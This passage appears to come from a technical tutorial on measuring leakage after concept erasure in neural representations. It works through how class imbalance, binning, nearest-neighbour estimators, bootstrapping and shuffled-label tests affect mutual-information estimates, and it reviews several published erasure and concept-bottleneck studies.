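Many concepts that people want to erase are rare. A treatment may appear in 1% of hospital records, and a label with many values, such as part of speech, usually has some values that are much rarer than others. This imbalance changes the true mutual information, even if the distribution of activations within each class stays the same. It also changes the estimation error, because the rare class has few samples.

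### The same classes at different frequencies

In the two-uniforms example, the activation is uniformly distributed over [−1, 1] in the narrow class and over [−2, 2] in the wide class. We now keep these distributions and change only the class frequencies, so that the wide class makes up 5% of the data.

1. The label entropy H(Z) is −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95 = 0.1985 nats.
2. All of the narrow class and half of the wide class fall in [−1, 1], so an inner value has probability 0.95 + 0.025 = 0.975.
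3. Given an inner value, the probability of the wide class is 0.025 ÷ 0.975 = 0.0256, which leaves 0.1192 nats of uncertainty. An outer value leaves none.
4. Hence H(Z|X) = 0.975 × 0.1192 = 0.1163 nats, and I(X;Z) = 0.1985 − 0.1163 = 0.082 nats.

If the narrow class is the rare one, H(Z) is still 0.1985 nats, but an inner value now has probability 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525 and raises the probability of the narrow class from 5% to only 9.5%. The entropy of Z given an inner value is 0.3145 nats, so I(X;Z) = 0.1985 − 0.525 × 0.3145 = 0.033 nats.

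| Share of data in the wide class | H(Z) (nats) | I(X;Z) (nats) | I(X;Z) ÷ H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.025 | 44% |
| 5% | 0.199 | 0.082 | 41% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.216 | 31% |
| 95% | 0.199 | 0.033 | 17% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.007 | 12% |

The two rare cases differ because half of the wide class lies where the narrow class never occurs. When the wide class is rare, we can classify the samples in that half with certainty, whereas every sample from a rare narrow class could have come from the common class.

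The mutual information peaks at ln(5/4) = 0.223 nats when the wide class makes up 40% of the data, rather than when the two classes are equally frequent.

An audit on a balanced benchmark can therefore give a very different figure from the one that applies in use. If a company correctly measures 0.216 nats on a test set with equal numbers from each class, but the wide class makes up 1% of its users, the leakage across all its users is 0.025 nats.

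### What dividing by H(Z) does

Dividing the mutual information by the label's entropy, H(Z), gives the share of the uncertainty about the label that the representation removes. This is useful because H(Z) varies widely with the label's frequency. Mutual information of 0.05 nats is 7% of the entropy of a balanced binary label, but 89% of the entropy of a binary label with a frequency of 1%.

The normalised value still depends on frequency (last column of the table). It rises from 31% to 44% as the wide class becomes rare, and falls to 12% as the narrow class becomes rare. If two concepts differ in frequency, neither the raw nor the normalised value can show which one is easier to separate after erasure.

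The denominator used to normalize the estimate also matters. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) measures how much information language models hold about labels such as the current token, or whether human raters preferred a response. The method scales each representation to length 1, compares it with 100 random reference directions, and turns the similarities into shares that sum to one, a kind of soft binning. The estimate is the entropy of the average shares over all samples, minus the average entropy within each label, weighted by label frequency. The method then divides this estimate by ln 100 = 4.605 nats, the largest entropy that 100 shares can have.

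With that denominator, even a label that the representation fully determines cannot score 1 if its entropy is low. The highest score is 0.15 for a balanced binary label and 0.012 for a binary label with a frequency of 1%. This does no harm when Conklin and colleagues compare models on human preferences, because every model gets the same texts and preference labels. It may matter for token labels, whose number and frequencies can differ between models because they depend on each model's vocabulary. Researchers who compare erasers can keep the sample and labels fixed, so that label frequency cannot explain a difference between two erasers.

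### Leaks that accuracy misses

Accuracy is a common alternative to mutual information, but it has a worse problem with rare classes. When the narrow class is 5% of the data, the wide class is more likely at every value of the activation. The best possible classifier therefore always guesses the wide class and is right 95% of the time, with or without the activation. Accuracy shows no leak, even though the mutual information is 0.033 nats.

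*A Semidefinite Programming Based Search Strategy for Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2014) argues that when mutual information is used to choose input features for a classifier, it is likely, though not guaranteed, to favour features that represent a minority class. In the paper's example, one feature identifies every member of the minority class and 80% of the majority, and another identifies only half of the minority.

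If the minority in that example is 5% of the data, a classifier based on the first feature is right 81% of the time, well below the 95% from always guessing the majority. Yet the feature has 0.076 nats of mutual information with Z, or 38% of H(Z). This advantage over accuracy holds for the true mutual information, and the paper adds that it can't be estimated accurately from limited data.

When a label has many values, a leak about a rare value can also be hard to see in the total. Suppose an eraser removes all information about 18 parts of speech, except that one making up 1% of the words remains perfectly identifiable. The leak is 0.056 nats. H(Z) can be as large as ln 18 = 2.89 nats, so the normalised leakage may be only about 2%. Estimating the information about each value against all the others, and normalising by the entropy of that binary label, would reveal the leak.

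### Binning error relative to a small entropy

For a binned activation that carries no information about the label, the leading error of the plug-in estimate is (B − 1)(K − 1)/(2N), which does not depend on class frequencies. With 10,000 samples, 30 bins and a binary label, the error is 29/20,000 = 0.00145 nats. That is 0.2% of H(Z) for a balanced label, 0.7% for a label present in 5% of samples, and 2.6% for one present in 1%.

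The threshold for detecting a leak behaves the same way. The 5% level of the chi-squared test is 0.0021 nats in all three cases, which is 0.3% of H(Z) for a balanced label but 3.8% for a 1% label. A leak about the rare concept therefore has to reveal a larger share of the label's entropy before the test detects it.

The approximation becomes less accurate as the rare class gets smaller. A class of 100 samples averages about 3.3 per bin, compared with 333 for the whole data set. If the bins are equally full, the exact average error is about 0.00157 nats, 8% more than the formula gives. At a frequency of 0.1%, the rare class has only ten samples for 30 bins. The exact error is then about 0.0013 nats, slightly below the formula, but H(Z) is only 0.0079 nats, so an activation with the concept perfectly erased would appear to remove 16% of the uncertainty about the label.

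When one class is rare, the average number of samples per bin across all classes can be high even though the rare class has the thin sampling that Paninski warns about, so an analyst should check the rare class's average separately. For a class of 100 samples, using 10 bins instead of 30 raises that average to ten and cuts the leading error to 0.8% of H(Z), but makes the resolution coarser.

*Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) proposes an estimator for a harder case, in which one variable has so many possible states that few occur more than once in the sample, and reports very low bias there. That case is more like binning a whole layer jointly than binning a single activation, where the common class still fills every bin.

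Conklin and colleagues computed soft-binned estimates using single tokens and sequences of two, three and four tokens as labels. The estimates for single tokens and for sequences of two or three began to settle by about 5,000 samples. Sequences of four are much rarer, and their estimates were noisy enough that some models appeared to exceed a theoretical limit. Sparse labels also tend to push these estimates upward. Averaging the soft bin assignments of only a few samples usually gives a more concentrated distribution than the label's true average, which makes the entropy within the label too low.

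### Neighbourhoods in a class of 20

The Ross estimator extends each sample's neighbourhood to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class, so rare classes have wider neighbourhoods. Suppose 20 of 2,000 samples belong to the rare class, the other 1,980 belong to the common class, and k = 3. On average, a rare sample's neighbourhood covers 3/20 = 15% of its class's distribution, while a common sample's covers 3/1,980 ≈ 0.15%. The estimator therefore smooths the rare class's density about a hundred times more heavily.

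If the wide class is the rare one, a typical neighbourhood extends 0.3 in each direction. A rare sample at 1.1 lies where only its own class occurs, so its true log ratio is ln 100 = 4.6. But its neighbourhood includes activations from 0.8 to 1, where the common class has about 200 samples, which reduces its term to about 0.4.

About 30% of the rare samples have a neighbourhood that crosses −1 or 1. The estimate averages about 0.018 nats, a quarter below the true value of 0.025. With 1,000 samples in each class, the true value would be 0.216 nats and the same smoothing error would be below 0.001 nats.

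This error can cause the analyst to miss a leak, but it cannot produce a false one, because the Ross terms still average zero when nothing leaks, even in a class this small. A high estimate for a rare concept is therefore more trustworthy than a low one, once the analyst has checked it against estimates from shuffled labels, which have the same label frequencies.

With k = 1 for the rare class, each neighbourhood contains 5% of the class and the shortfall drops to about 8%. The analyst can keep a larger k for the common class, because each sample's term in the formula has its own k and the terms still average to zero when the representation carries no information about the label. Choosing k in proportion to class size would smooth both classes equally, but the common class would then need k = 99 to match k = 1 in the rare class, which would reduce resolution without any benefit.

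The estimate still varies randomly in either case. On average, 10 of the 20 rare samples fall outside [−1, 1], but in a particular data set the number could easily be 8 or 12. This alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 0.006 nats, a quarter of the true value. Collecting more samples from the common class would not reduce this variation, because it comes from the 20 rare ones.

An alternative is the reversed design of Bulinski and Kozhevin, which *A note on the unbiased estimation of mutual information* (2021) also uses. It takes a fixed number of the nearest samples and counts those with the same label. The neighbourhoods no longer widen for a rare class, but its counts become tiny. If the representation carries no information about the label, a sample from a class of 20 in a dataset of 2,000 has on average only about one other member of its class among its 100 nearest neighbours.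 The logarithm of such a small count is badly biased. The 2021 paper contributes an exact formula for this bias, so the analyst can subtract it.

### When a class has k or fewer members

The Ross formula uses the distance from each point to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same class, so with k = 3 it is undefined for a class of three points. Programs handle this case differently, and their users may not notice.

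For a class of three samples, scikit-learn lowers k to 2, so each sample's neighbourhood extends to the farthest member of its class. If the three samples form a tight cluster, the leak still appears in the estimate. If one lies far from the other two, all three neighbourhoods become large and the leak may not appear.

Scikit-learn also drops labels that occur only once, and does so deliberately. A test in Debian's copy of the library's test file, *test_mutual_info.py*, draws about 100 values from two overlapping uniform classes, then adds one sample of a third class at 10, far from the others. The test passes only if the estimate stays exactly the same.

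Leaving the sample out is reasonable, since one sample can't show how its class is spread. But if the third class has a true frequency of 1 in 101 and always lies near 10, it adds about 0.052 nats to the true mutual information. In a data set with hundreds of labels that each occur once, the estimate describes only the remaining labels.

Bowyer and colleagues' rule sets the whole estimate to zero, so when k = 3, one label with three members among 10,000 samples is enough to make a representation that completely leaks every other label look perfectly erased. According to its documentation, the R function *mi_knn* has a setting, on by default, that lets the calculation continue with a suboptimal k. With any program, a table of class sizes next to the estimate would let readers check whether any of these rules applied.

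Merging rare labels into an "other" category gives the program enough neighbours, but the estimate then measures information about the merged label, which cannot exceed the information about the original one.

### Making the classes count equally

The unweighted Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how well the representation separates the classes, regardless of how common they are. It is the mutual information that the same class distributions would have if every class were equally frequent. For the two-uniforms activation, it is 0.216 nats at any class frequency. For K classes, it cannot exceed ln K, according to *Jensen–Shannon Divergence (JSD)*, a documentation page for the Python library infomeasure.

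Ross suggests two ways to estimate it. One is to draw equal numbers of samples from each class. The other is to keep all the samples and weight each term in the average by 1/(K × P(z)), where P(z) is the frequency of the sample's class, so that every class has the same total weight.

The second method, as Ross states it, is incomplete because it rebalances the average but not the overall density p(x) that each term compares with the class density. The estimator gets p(x) from the count of all samples in the neighbourhood, and the common class still dominates that count. The result is therefore the average divergence of the classes from the imbalanced population, when it should be their average divergence from an equal mixture of the classes.

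The table shows the difference for the two-uniforms activation with unlimited data.

| Share of data in the wide class | Only the average reweighted (nats) | Overall density rebalanced too (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.982 | 0.216 |
| 5% | 0.595 | 0.216 |
| 50% | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 95% | 0.323 | 0.216 |
| 99% | 0.342 | 0.216 |

The value in the first row exceeds ln 2 = 0.693, the maximum possible divergence between two classes. The incomplete formula exceeds the true divergence by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the equal mixture from the actual population, so it never underestimates. This excess is zero if the class distributions are identical, so the formula still gives the right answer after perfect erasure. If erasure leaves some information about the concept, the formula overestimates how much remains, and more so for a rare class whose distribution extends outside that of the common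 class.

Weighting the neighbours as well, by dividing the count for each class by that class's size, produces large errors when there are few neighbours. In the data set with 20 rare samples, the neighbourhood of a common sample with k = 3 contains no rare sample 97% of the time. The weighted count for the rare class is then zero, and the sample's term is ln 2 even if the activation carries no information. When the terms are averaged with equal weight on both classes, a perfectly erased activation would appear to leak about 0.3 nats.

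Balanced subsampling avoids this because the ordinary Ross formula applies to the subsample without weights. The analyst keeps all 20 rare samples, draws 20 common ones at random, computes the estimate, and repeats this many times with different draws. Averaging the estimates removes most of the variance from choosing the common samples. The variance from the rare samples remains because the same 20 appear in every draw, so the average can be inaccurate even when the estimates agree closely.

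With bins, reweighting is easier and wastes less data. The analyst computes the share of each class that falls in each bin, mixes those shares equally to get the overall distribution, and puts both into the formula. For two classes with N₁ and N₂ samples and no leakage, the leading error is

(B − 1)/8 × (1/N₁ + 1/N₂) nats.

With 30 bins, 100 rare samples and 9,900 common ones, reweighting the classes equally gives an error of 0.037 nats. Subsampling to 100 per class doubles this to 0.073 nats, because the common class's bin shares become as noisy as the rare class's. Both errors are far larger than the ordinary estimate's 0.00145 nats, because the rare class's sampling error now gets as much weight as the common class's. Even relative to the label entropy, reweighting doubles the error, from 2.6% of H(Z) for the imbalanced data to 5.3% of ln 2, the entropy of balanced labels.

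### Who the leak exposes

I(X;Z) at the actual class frequencies measures how much an observer learns in the population where the system is used. The unweighted divergence does not measure this, and balancing the data would give a wrong answer. If the audit sample's class frequencies differ from that population's, the analyst can use the binned method above but mix the classes in the population's proportions.

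An average over the population can be low even when a small group is seriously exposed. An analyst can reveal this by reporting each class's divergence from the overall distribution alongside the frequency-weighted mean. When the wide class is 5% of the data, half of its members have activations that identify their class with certainty. Its divergence is 1.164 nats, compared with 0.025 for the narrow class, and it contributes 0.058 of the total 0.082 nats, or 71%.

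In the opposite case, where the narrow class makes up 5% of the data, its divergence is 0.644 nats. Its members are more exposed than one would infer from the average of 0.033, but no activation value raises the probability of belonging to that class above 9.5%. For a hospital worried about disclosing a rare treatment, the difference between these two cases probably matters more than either average.

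A class's divergence cannot exceed ln(1/P(z)), which is 3.0 nats at a frequency of 5% and 4.6 nats at 1%. It should therefore be compared with this bound, just as I(X;Z) is compared with H(Z). Like I(X;Z), the divergence changes with the class frequencies, so it describes exposure in one population and does not measure separability.

With the Ross estimator, averaging the terms within each class gives these divergences without extra computation, but the averages are noisy for rare classes. With 20 members and k = 3, the average for a perfectly erased activation would have a standard deviation of about 0.13 nats if the terms were independent. This is small compared with a divergence of 1 or 2 nats but large enough to hide a subtle leak, so the analyst should compare the average with the same class's average under shuffled labels.

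## What studies of concept leakage have reported, and how their numbers can be checked

Most studies of concept erasure report how well a classifier recovers the concept. Histogram and nearest-neighbour estimates of mutual information are more common in related work on interpretability, where "leakage" may mean something other than concept information that remains after erasure.

### Classifiers as estimators

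*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines perfect erasure as zero mutual information but measures leakage with a classifier, because direct estimates are unreliable for high-dimensional embeddings. The classifier gives each label a probability q(z|x), and its cross-entropy is the average of −ln q(z|x) over the samples. The leakage estimate is

Î = H(Z) − cross-entropy.

The classifier's cross-entropy equals H(Z|X) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the predicted ones. That divergence is never negative, so the estimate, H(Z) minus the cross-entropy, cannot exceed I(X;Z), apart from sampling error. This holds only for samples that the classifier did not train on. A network that has memorised its training labels has a cross-entropy near zero on them, which brings the estimate close to H(Z) whatever the representation contains.

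For the two-uniforms activation, the true mutual information is 0.216 nats. A classifier that gives class 0 a probability of 60% inside [−1, 1] and class 1 a probability of 90% outside it yields an estimate of 0.182 nats. Raising those probabilities to 95% and 99% lowers the estimate to −0.084 nats. Both versions are 75% accurate, so the drop comes entirely from overconfidence.

Chowdhury and colleagues used scikit-learn's neural network classifier with its default settings. In their simulations, each of two groups had its own finite set of random points in three dimensions, and they drew 10,000 samples from each group. The estimate was still high after LEACE. Two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, lowered it but also destroyed much of the other information. Their own eraser, which maps both groups onto one shared set of points, brought the estimate to zero without that loss.

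The true leakage is known for both erasers. LEACE removes one direction, and random points almost never coincide afterwards, so each erased point still determines its group and the leakage remains 0.693 nats. If the classifier's estimate is lower, the difference is the classifier's error. For the new eraser, the true leakage is zero by construction.

Chowdhury and colleagues also erased gender from GloVe word vectors and religion from 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embeddings of online comments. Their eraser again gave the lowest leakage estimates, but it had to use estimated densities, so the proof of zero leakage no longer applied. A high estimate for another eraser on these data is good evidence of a leak, but a low one doesn't rule out a leak because the classifier used for the estimate can miss it.

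### What other erasure studies report

Avitan and colleagues define target leakage as a probe's performance on test data, and report it for 39 text settings and 80 image settings. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the class distributions match, and count it as successful if nonlinear predictors fail to recover the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* aims for zero mutual information, trains with a kernel-based measure of dependence, and checks the result with dependence tests on held-out data and with nonlinear probes. None of these studies applied a histogram or nearest-neighbour estimator to the erased vectors, and published examples of this appear to be rare.

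Probe accuracy implies a minimum amount of mutual information. For a balanced binary label, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.131 nats at 75% accuracy and 0.020 nats at 60%. A probe can reach 75% accuracy on the two-uniforms activation, which carries 0.216 nats, so the bound can be well below the true value.

Some erasure studies report description length instead. To compute it, the analyst splits the labelled samples into blocks and predicts the labels in each block with a classifier trained on the earlier blocks. The description length is the total cross-entropy of these predictions. Subtracting the description length per sample from H(Z) gives another conservative estimate of leakage. This estimate is usually lower than the one from a fully trained classifier, because the early predictions come from classifiers with little training data.

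Certifying that a representation is safe requires an upper bound on its mutual information with the sensitive attribute. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a test that a representation passes only if a high-confidence upper bound is below a limit set by how much unfairness is tolerated. Samples alone cannot supply a useful upper bound for an arbitrary continuous representation, because the label might alternate in stripes too fine for the sample to show. The bound must also use knowledge of how the system produced the representation, such as the amount of noise it added.

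### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then uses only those predictions to choose a final answer, such as the species. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured how much extra information the learned concepts carry. Their concepts-task score for concept i is

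max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉᵢ is the learned activation, cᵢ the true concept and y the task label. The baseline is the information that the true concept has about the task, whereas the target in erasure is zero.

They compared the score with the harm leakage does when a person corrects the model. To measure this harm, they replaced every learned concept with its true value and calculated how far task accuracy fell below that of a predictor trained on true concepts. This harm can be invisible in ordinary accuracy. Two models of simulated 3D shapes both predicted every concept and task label correctly, but the shortfall was zero for one and 67 percentage points for the other.

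Across eight data sets, the concepts-task score's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Correlations for a second score, which measures extra information about other concepts, ranged from 0.41 to 0.86, and those for an older score based on classifiers ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. Six of the data sets are versions of three simulated ones, and the other two contain bird photographs and images of skin lesions.

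These correlations show that the scores help to rank models trained on the same data. They provide little evidence that the scores are accurate in nats, since an estimator that always returned half the true value would have the same correlations. The models also differed in how strongly training rewarded correct concepts, and any quantity that tracks this setting would correlate with the loss.

Parisini and colleagues used the KSG nearest-neighbour estimator, which assumes two continuous variables, but the concept annotations and the task label are discrete, so many samples coincide exactly. On 1,000 samples of two binary variables, the original KSG formula with k = 3 returns about 9 nats regardless of how the variables are related. Adding tiny independent noise to both variables fixes this, as does using the estimators for mixtures. For the baseline term, where both variables are discrete,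 it is simpler to count how often each pair of values occurs.

As a check, they scored models that pass only 0s and 1s to the final predictor and therefore cannot leak. The scores did not differ significantly from zero, whereas the older classifier-based score was clearly positive. This helps detect false leaks, but it can miss an error that affects both terms of the difference. If the learned concepts are nearly binary, for example, a mishandled tie may distort both terms equally, so the errors cancel.

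### Normalising by a continuous entropy

The concepts-task score divides by the entropy of a discrete label, which is sound. The score for other concepts divides I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) by the square root of H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ), where ĉᵢ and ĉⱼ are continuous activations. Their differential entropies depend on their scale and can be zero or negative.

Suppose two activations share 0.2 nats and each is uniform over an interval of width 0.5. Each has a differential entropy of ln 0.5 = −0.693 nats, so dividing the shared information by the square root of the product of the entropies gives 0.2/0.693 = 0.29. Shrinking both intervals to a width of 0.05 reduces this ratio to 0.07, although the activations still share 0.2 nats. If either width is 1, the denominator is zero. If one entropy is positive and the other negative, the square root is not a real number. Binning the activations before computing the entropies would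 avoid negative values, but the result would then depend on the bin width.

The score's correlations suggest that it may still rank similar models well, but it cannot be interpreted consistently as a share of information. For leakage about a discrete concept label, using H(Z) avoids this problem.

Parisini and colleagues also warn that the bias of these estimators depends on the dimension of the variables, so they do not subtract an estimate for a single number from an estimate for a vector. The same caution applies to comparing estimates from before and after erasure if the eraser changes the number of dimensions, as Avitan and colleagues say the Obliviator method can.

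### Extra information that a difference can hide

The concepts-task score can be zero even when the learned activation stores something other than the concept. Suppose the task label encodes two independent fair bits, a and b, and the true concept is a. If the activation stores only b, the activation and the true concept each share 0.693 nats of information with the task label. The difference is zero, although the activation contains no information about a.

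Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the learned concepts add about y once the true ones are known. This is 0.693 nats in the example. They estimate it as the cross-entropy of a classifier given only the true concepts, minus the cross-entropy of one given both the true and learned concepts.

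Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on the corresponding conditional entropy, but the difference between the two cross-entropies is not a bound in either direction. A poor first classifier makes the estimate too high, and a poor second classifier makes it too low or even negative. Estimating leakage after erasure needs only one classifier, because H(Z) is computed from the label frequencies, so the estimate is still a lower bound.

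Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that not all leakage is harmful. When the annotated concepts are not enough to determine the task, a model may need extra information to be accurate, and suitable training can keep it responsive to human corrections. A high leakage score therefore shows that extra information is present, but not whether it is harmful.

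### Ten bins per embedding dimension

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, looked for dimensions that encode properties such as negation and tense. For each property, they generated 1,000 pairs of sentences, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". They embedded the sentences with three language models, including BERT, and sorted each dimension's values into ten equal-count bins. They labeled each sentence by whether it came first or second in its pair.

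They describe ten bins as a balance between preserving information and keeping the estimate simple. With 2,000 sentences and two labels, the leading term of the sampling error is 9/4,000, or about 0.002 nats. If none of BERT's 768 dimensions carried information about the label, about one would still have an estimate above 0.007 nats by chance. Sampling error is therefore small, but the bins may lose information. For the two-uniforms activation, ten equal-count bins keep 0.173 of the 0.216 nats.

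The published importance score is a weighted sum of mutual information (0.2), a significance test (0.6) and classifier weights (0.2), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rescaling does not preserve the original values. In Karwa and Singh's control set of unrelated sentence pairs, the best dimension scored 0.37, although the significance test did not distinguish any dimension. If the test contributed nothing, the highest possible score was 0.4, so a dimension with no real information came close to the maximum. This happened because rescaling gives the largest chance fluctuation a value of 1.

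The scores identify useful dimensions. For most properties, a logistic regression on fewer than 12 top-ranked dimensions reached 95% of the accuracy it had with all dimensions. These results are for intact embeddings, and the method would need unscaled estimates in nats to show how much information about a concept remained after erasure.

### Why a stable bootstrap estimate can be wrong

The bootstrap is a common way to check how much an estimate varies. The analyst draws samples at random from the data, with replacement, to make a new data set of the same size, then recomputes the estimate. Repeating this many times, perhaps 1,000, gives a spread of results.

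That spread in the estimates approximates how much they vary from sample to sample, not how far they are from the true value. A program that always returned zero would show no variation, even if the true value were large.

*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes using Expectation of Integral* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) includes an example in which the more stable estimate was less accurate. The paper studies representations that should not reveal a continuous attribute, such as age. Its fairness measure is the average distance between the representation's overall distribution and its distribution at each value of the attribute. Kong, Kim and Kim estimated this measure on 100 simulated data sets of 100 samples each, for which they could calculate the true value. In one setting, splitting the attribute into two bins gave an average error of 0.012, and their figures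 imply a standard deviation of 0.032. With four bins, the standard deviation fell to 0.025 but the average error rose to 0.056.

The bootstrap causes a further problem for neighbour estimators because it duplicates samples. About 63% of the entries in a resampled data set have at least one exact copy. A copy has the same activation and label, so it looks like a very close neighbour from the same class.

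The effect of bootstrapping can be calculated for a perfectly erased activation, two equally common classes and the Ross estimator with k = 3. The estimate averages zero on the original data but about 0.165 nats on bootstrap samples. A larger sample does not reduce this bias, nor does adding tiny noise to separate the duplicated points. With plenty of data, 1,000 bootstrap estimates would cluster closely around 0.165 nats even though there is no leakage.

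The error can be larger when both variables are continuous. About 8% of entries have three or more copies, which fill all three nearest-neighbour places. In a sample of 200 with no other repeated values, each of these entries contributes about 4 nats when the variables are unrelated, and together they add about 0.3 nats to the average.

Bootstrapping also inflates histogram estimates, though less severely, because resampling adds the sampling error a second time. For a perfectly erased activation with 10,000 samples, 30 bins and a binary label, the plug-in estimate averages 0.00145 nats, and the average over bootstrap resamples is about 0.0029 nats.

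Drawing random halves of the data without replacement avoids duplicate data points. If the estimator behaves roughly like an average, the spread of the half-sample estimates approximates the standard error of the full-sample estimate. This spread does not measure the estimator's bias.

### Shuffled labels

An analyst can find out what an analysis returns when nothing leaks by shuffling the labels, keeping the representations unchanged and repeating every step. Those steps include choosing bin edges, trying several values of k, clipping negative values and picking the highest-scoring unit. If r of R shuffled results are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (r + 1)/(R + 1). With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

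A result above almost all the shuffled ones is strong evidence of dependence if the shuffling respects the structure of the data. Suppose 100 authors wrote 10,000 texts and the concept is the author's gender. Texts by the same author have similar representations and always have the same label, so a neighbour estimate can be high even if the representations reveal only who wrote each text. Shuffling labels across individual texts would make this look like a leak about gender in general. Shuffling labels across authors, so that all texts by one person still share a label, gives the right comparison. For pairs like those of Karwa and Singh, the appropriate shuffle swaps the two labels within randomly chosen pairs.

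Leakage also needs to be measured on different samples from those used to fit the eraser, because an estimate on the fitting samples can look better than perfect erasure. LEACE makes the class means exactly equal in the fitting samples, whereas shuffled labels leave small differences between means. Suppose an analyst trains and scores a logistic regression on the same 20,000 samples, each with 768 activations. With shuffled labels, the estimated leakage is about 768/40,000 = 0.019 nats. With the real labels, it is exactly zero if LEACE was fitted on those samples.

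Shuffling cannot reveal leaks that the estimator cannot detect. For example, with the label that alternates in a thousand stripes, a neighbour estimate from 200 samples is near zero with or without shuffling.

### Varying the bins, k and the sample size

Changing the number of bins affects estimates differently depending on whether they reflect a real leak or sampling error. The table gives approximate average plug-in estimates from 2,000 samples of the two-uniforms activation, before and after an eraser makes both classes uniform on [−2, 2].

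| Equal-width bins | Before erasure (nats) | After perfect erasure (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.216 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.218 | 0.005 |
| 40 | 0.221 | 0.010 |
| 80 | 0.226 | 0.020 |

As the number of bins increases, the estimate for the leaking activation barely changes, while the estimate after erasure grows in proportion to the number of bins. For a neighbour estimator, an estimate that falls steadily as k rises suggests blurring. An analyst who reports the highest value from a sweep over bin counts or k should also take the highest value from each shuffled run.

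Recomputing the estimate on a smaller sample gives a similar test. When cells are reasonably full, the plug-in estimate is roughly the binned information plus an error proportional to 1/N. With 40 bins, halving the sample to 1,000 raises the average estimate after perfect erasure from 0.010 to about 0.020 nats. Doubling the full-sample estimate and subtracting the half-sample estimate removes the 1/N error and gives zero. For the leaking activation, the same calculation gives 2 × 0.2205 − 0.2253 = 0.216 nats. The subsamples should keep the class frequencies fixed, since the true value depends on them.

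A flat curve of the estimate against sample size does not prove that the estimate has converged. If a layer is binned into so many cells that each sample has its own, the estimate equals the label entropy at both 5,000 and 10,000 samples. The neighbour estimate for the striped label, by contrast, stays near zero at both 100 and 200 samples.

If a classifier's estimate is still rising as training data is added, the lower bound can still improve. Comparing the classifier's estimate with a neighbour estimate can also help. In the earlier example of 768 Gaussian activations with unequal spread, the Ross estimate was −1.16 nats, but a classifier given the length of each vector would recover almost the full 0.693 nats. If the neighbour estimate is high and the classifier's estimate is near zero, the classifier may be too weak, or ties or grouped samples may be affecting the neighbour estimate.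 Shuffling with the groups kept intact helps to distinguish these explanations.

### Planting a leak of known size

None of the checks so far measures how much of a real leak the analysis recovers. For that, the analyst can add a leak whose size is known:

1. Take the erased representations and shuffle their labels, so that no real leak remains.
2. For a balanced binary label, give each sample a random bit that agrees with its label 60% of the time. The bit carries 0.020 nats about the label. With 55% agreement, it carries 0.005.
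3. Replace one activation with a random number that has an equal chance of being positive or negative. Draw its size from 0 to 1 if the bit is 0, and from 1 to 2 if the bit is 1.
4. Run the full analysis, and repeat with new random draws.

The new activation determines the bit exactly, so the representation has 0.020 nats of information about the label. The activation has a mean of zero for both values of the bit, so the planted leak resembles one that mean-matching erasure would leave.

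With 10,000 samples and ten equal-count bins, the plug-in estimate for this activation averages about 0.017 nats. Binning loses a fifth of the information because two of the bins straddle −1 or 1, while sampling error adds 0.0005 nats. Comparing these estimates with those from shuffled labels shows how often the analysis would detect a leak of 0.020 nats. If it usually misses a leak of that size, a null result on the real labels cannot rule one out.

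Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure in a similar way. They simulated 30 levels of leakage by changing how many input features influenced the learned concepts but not the true ones. They used data sets of 500, 2,000 or 10,000 samples and compared three classifiers: a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. To correct overconfidence, they used temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

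Estimated leakage generally fell as the planted leakage fell, and XGBoost followed this trend most consistently. A few estimates were negative, which the paper attributes to noise and limits of the implementation. The order of the 30 leakage levels was known, but the paper does not compare the estimates with true values in nats. The experiment therefore gives more support for using the measure to rank models than for using it to state how much information leaks.

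A planted leak tests only whether the analysis can detect leaks of the same kind. If the analyst plants an exclusive-or leak in the signs of two activations, an analysis of single units would find only sampling error. A nearest-neighbour estimate over the whole layer could in principle detect the leak, but probably not if the other 766 activations dominate the distances. Analysts can learn which kinds of leak the analysis detects by planting them in single units, in pairs and across many units, at several scales.
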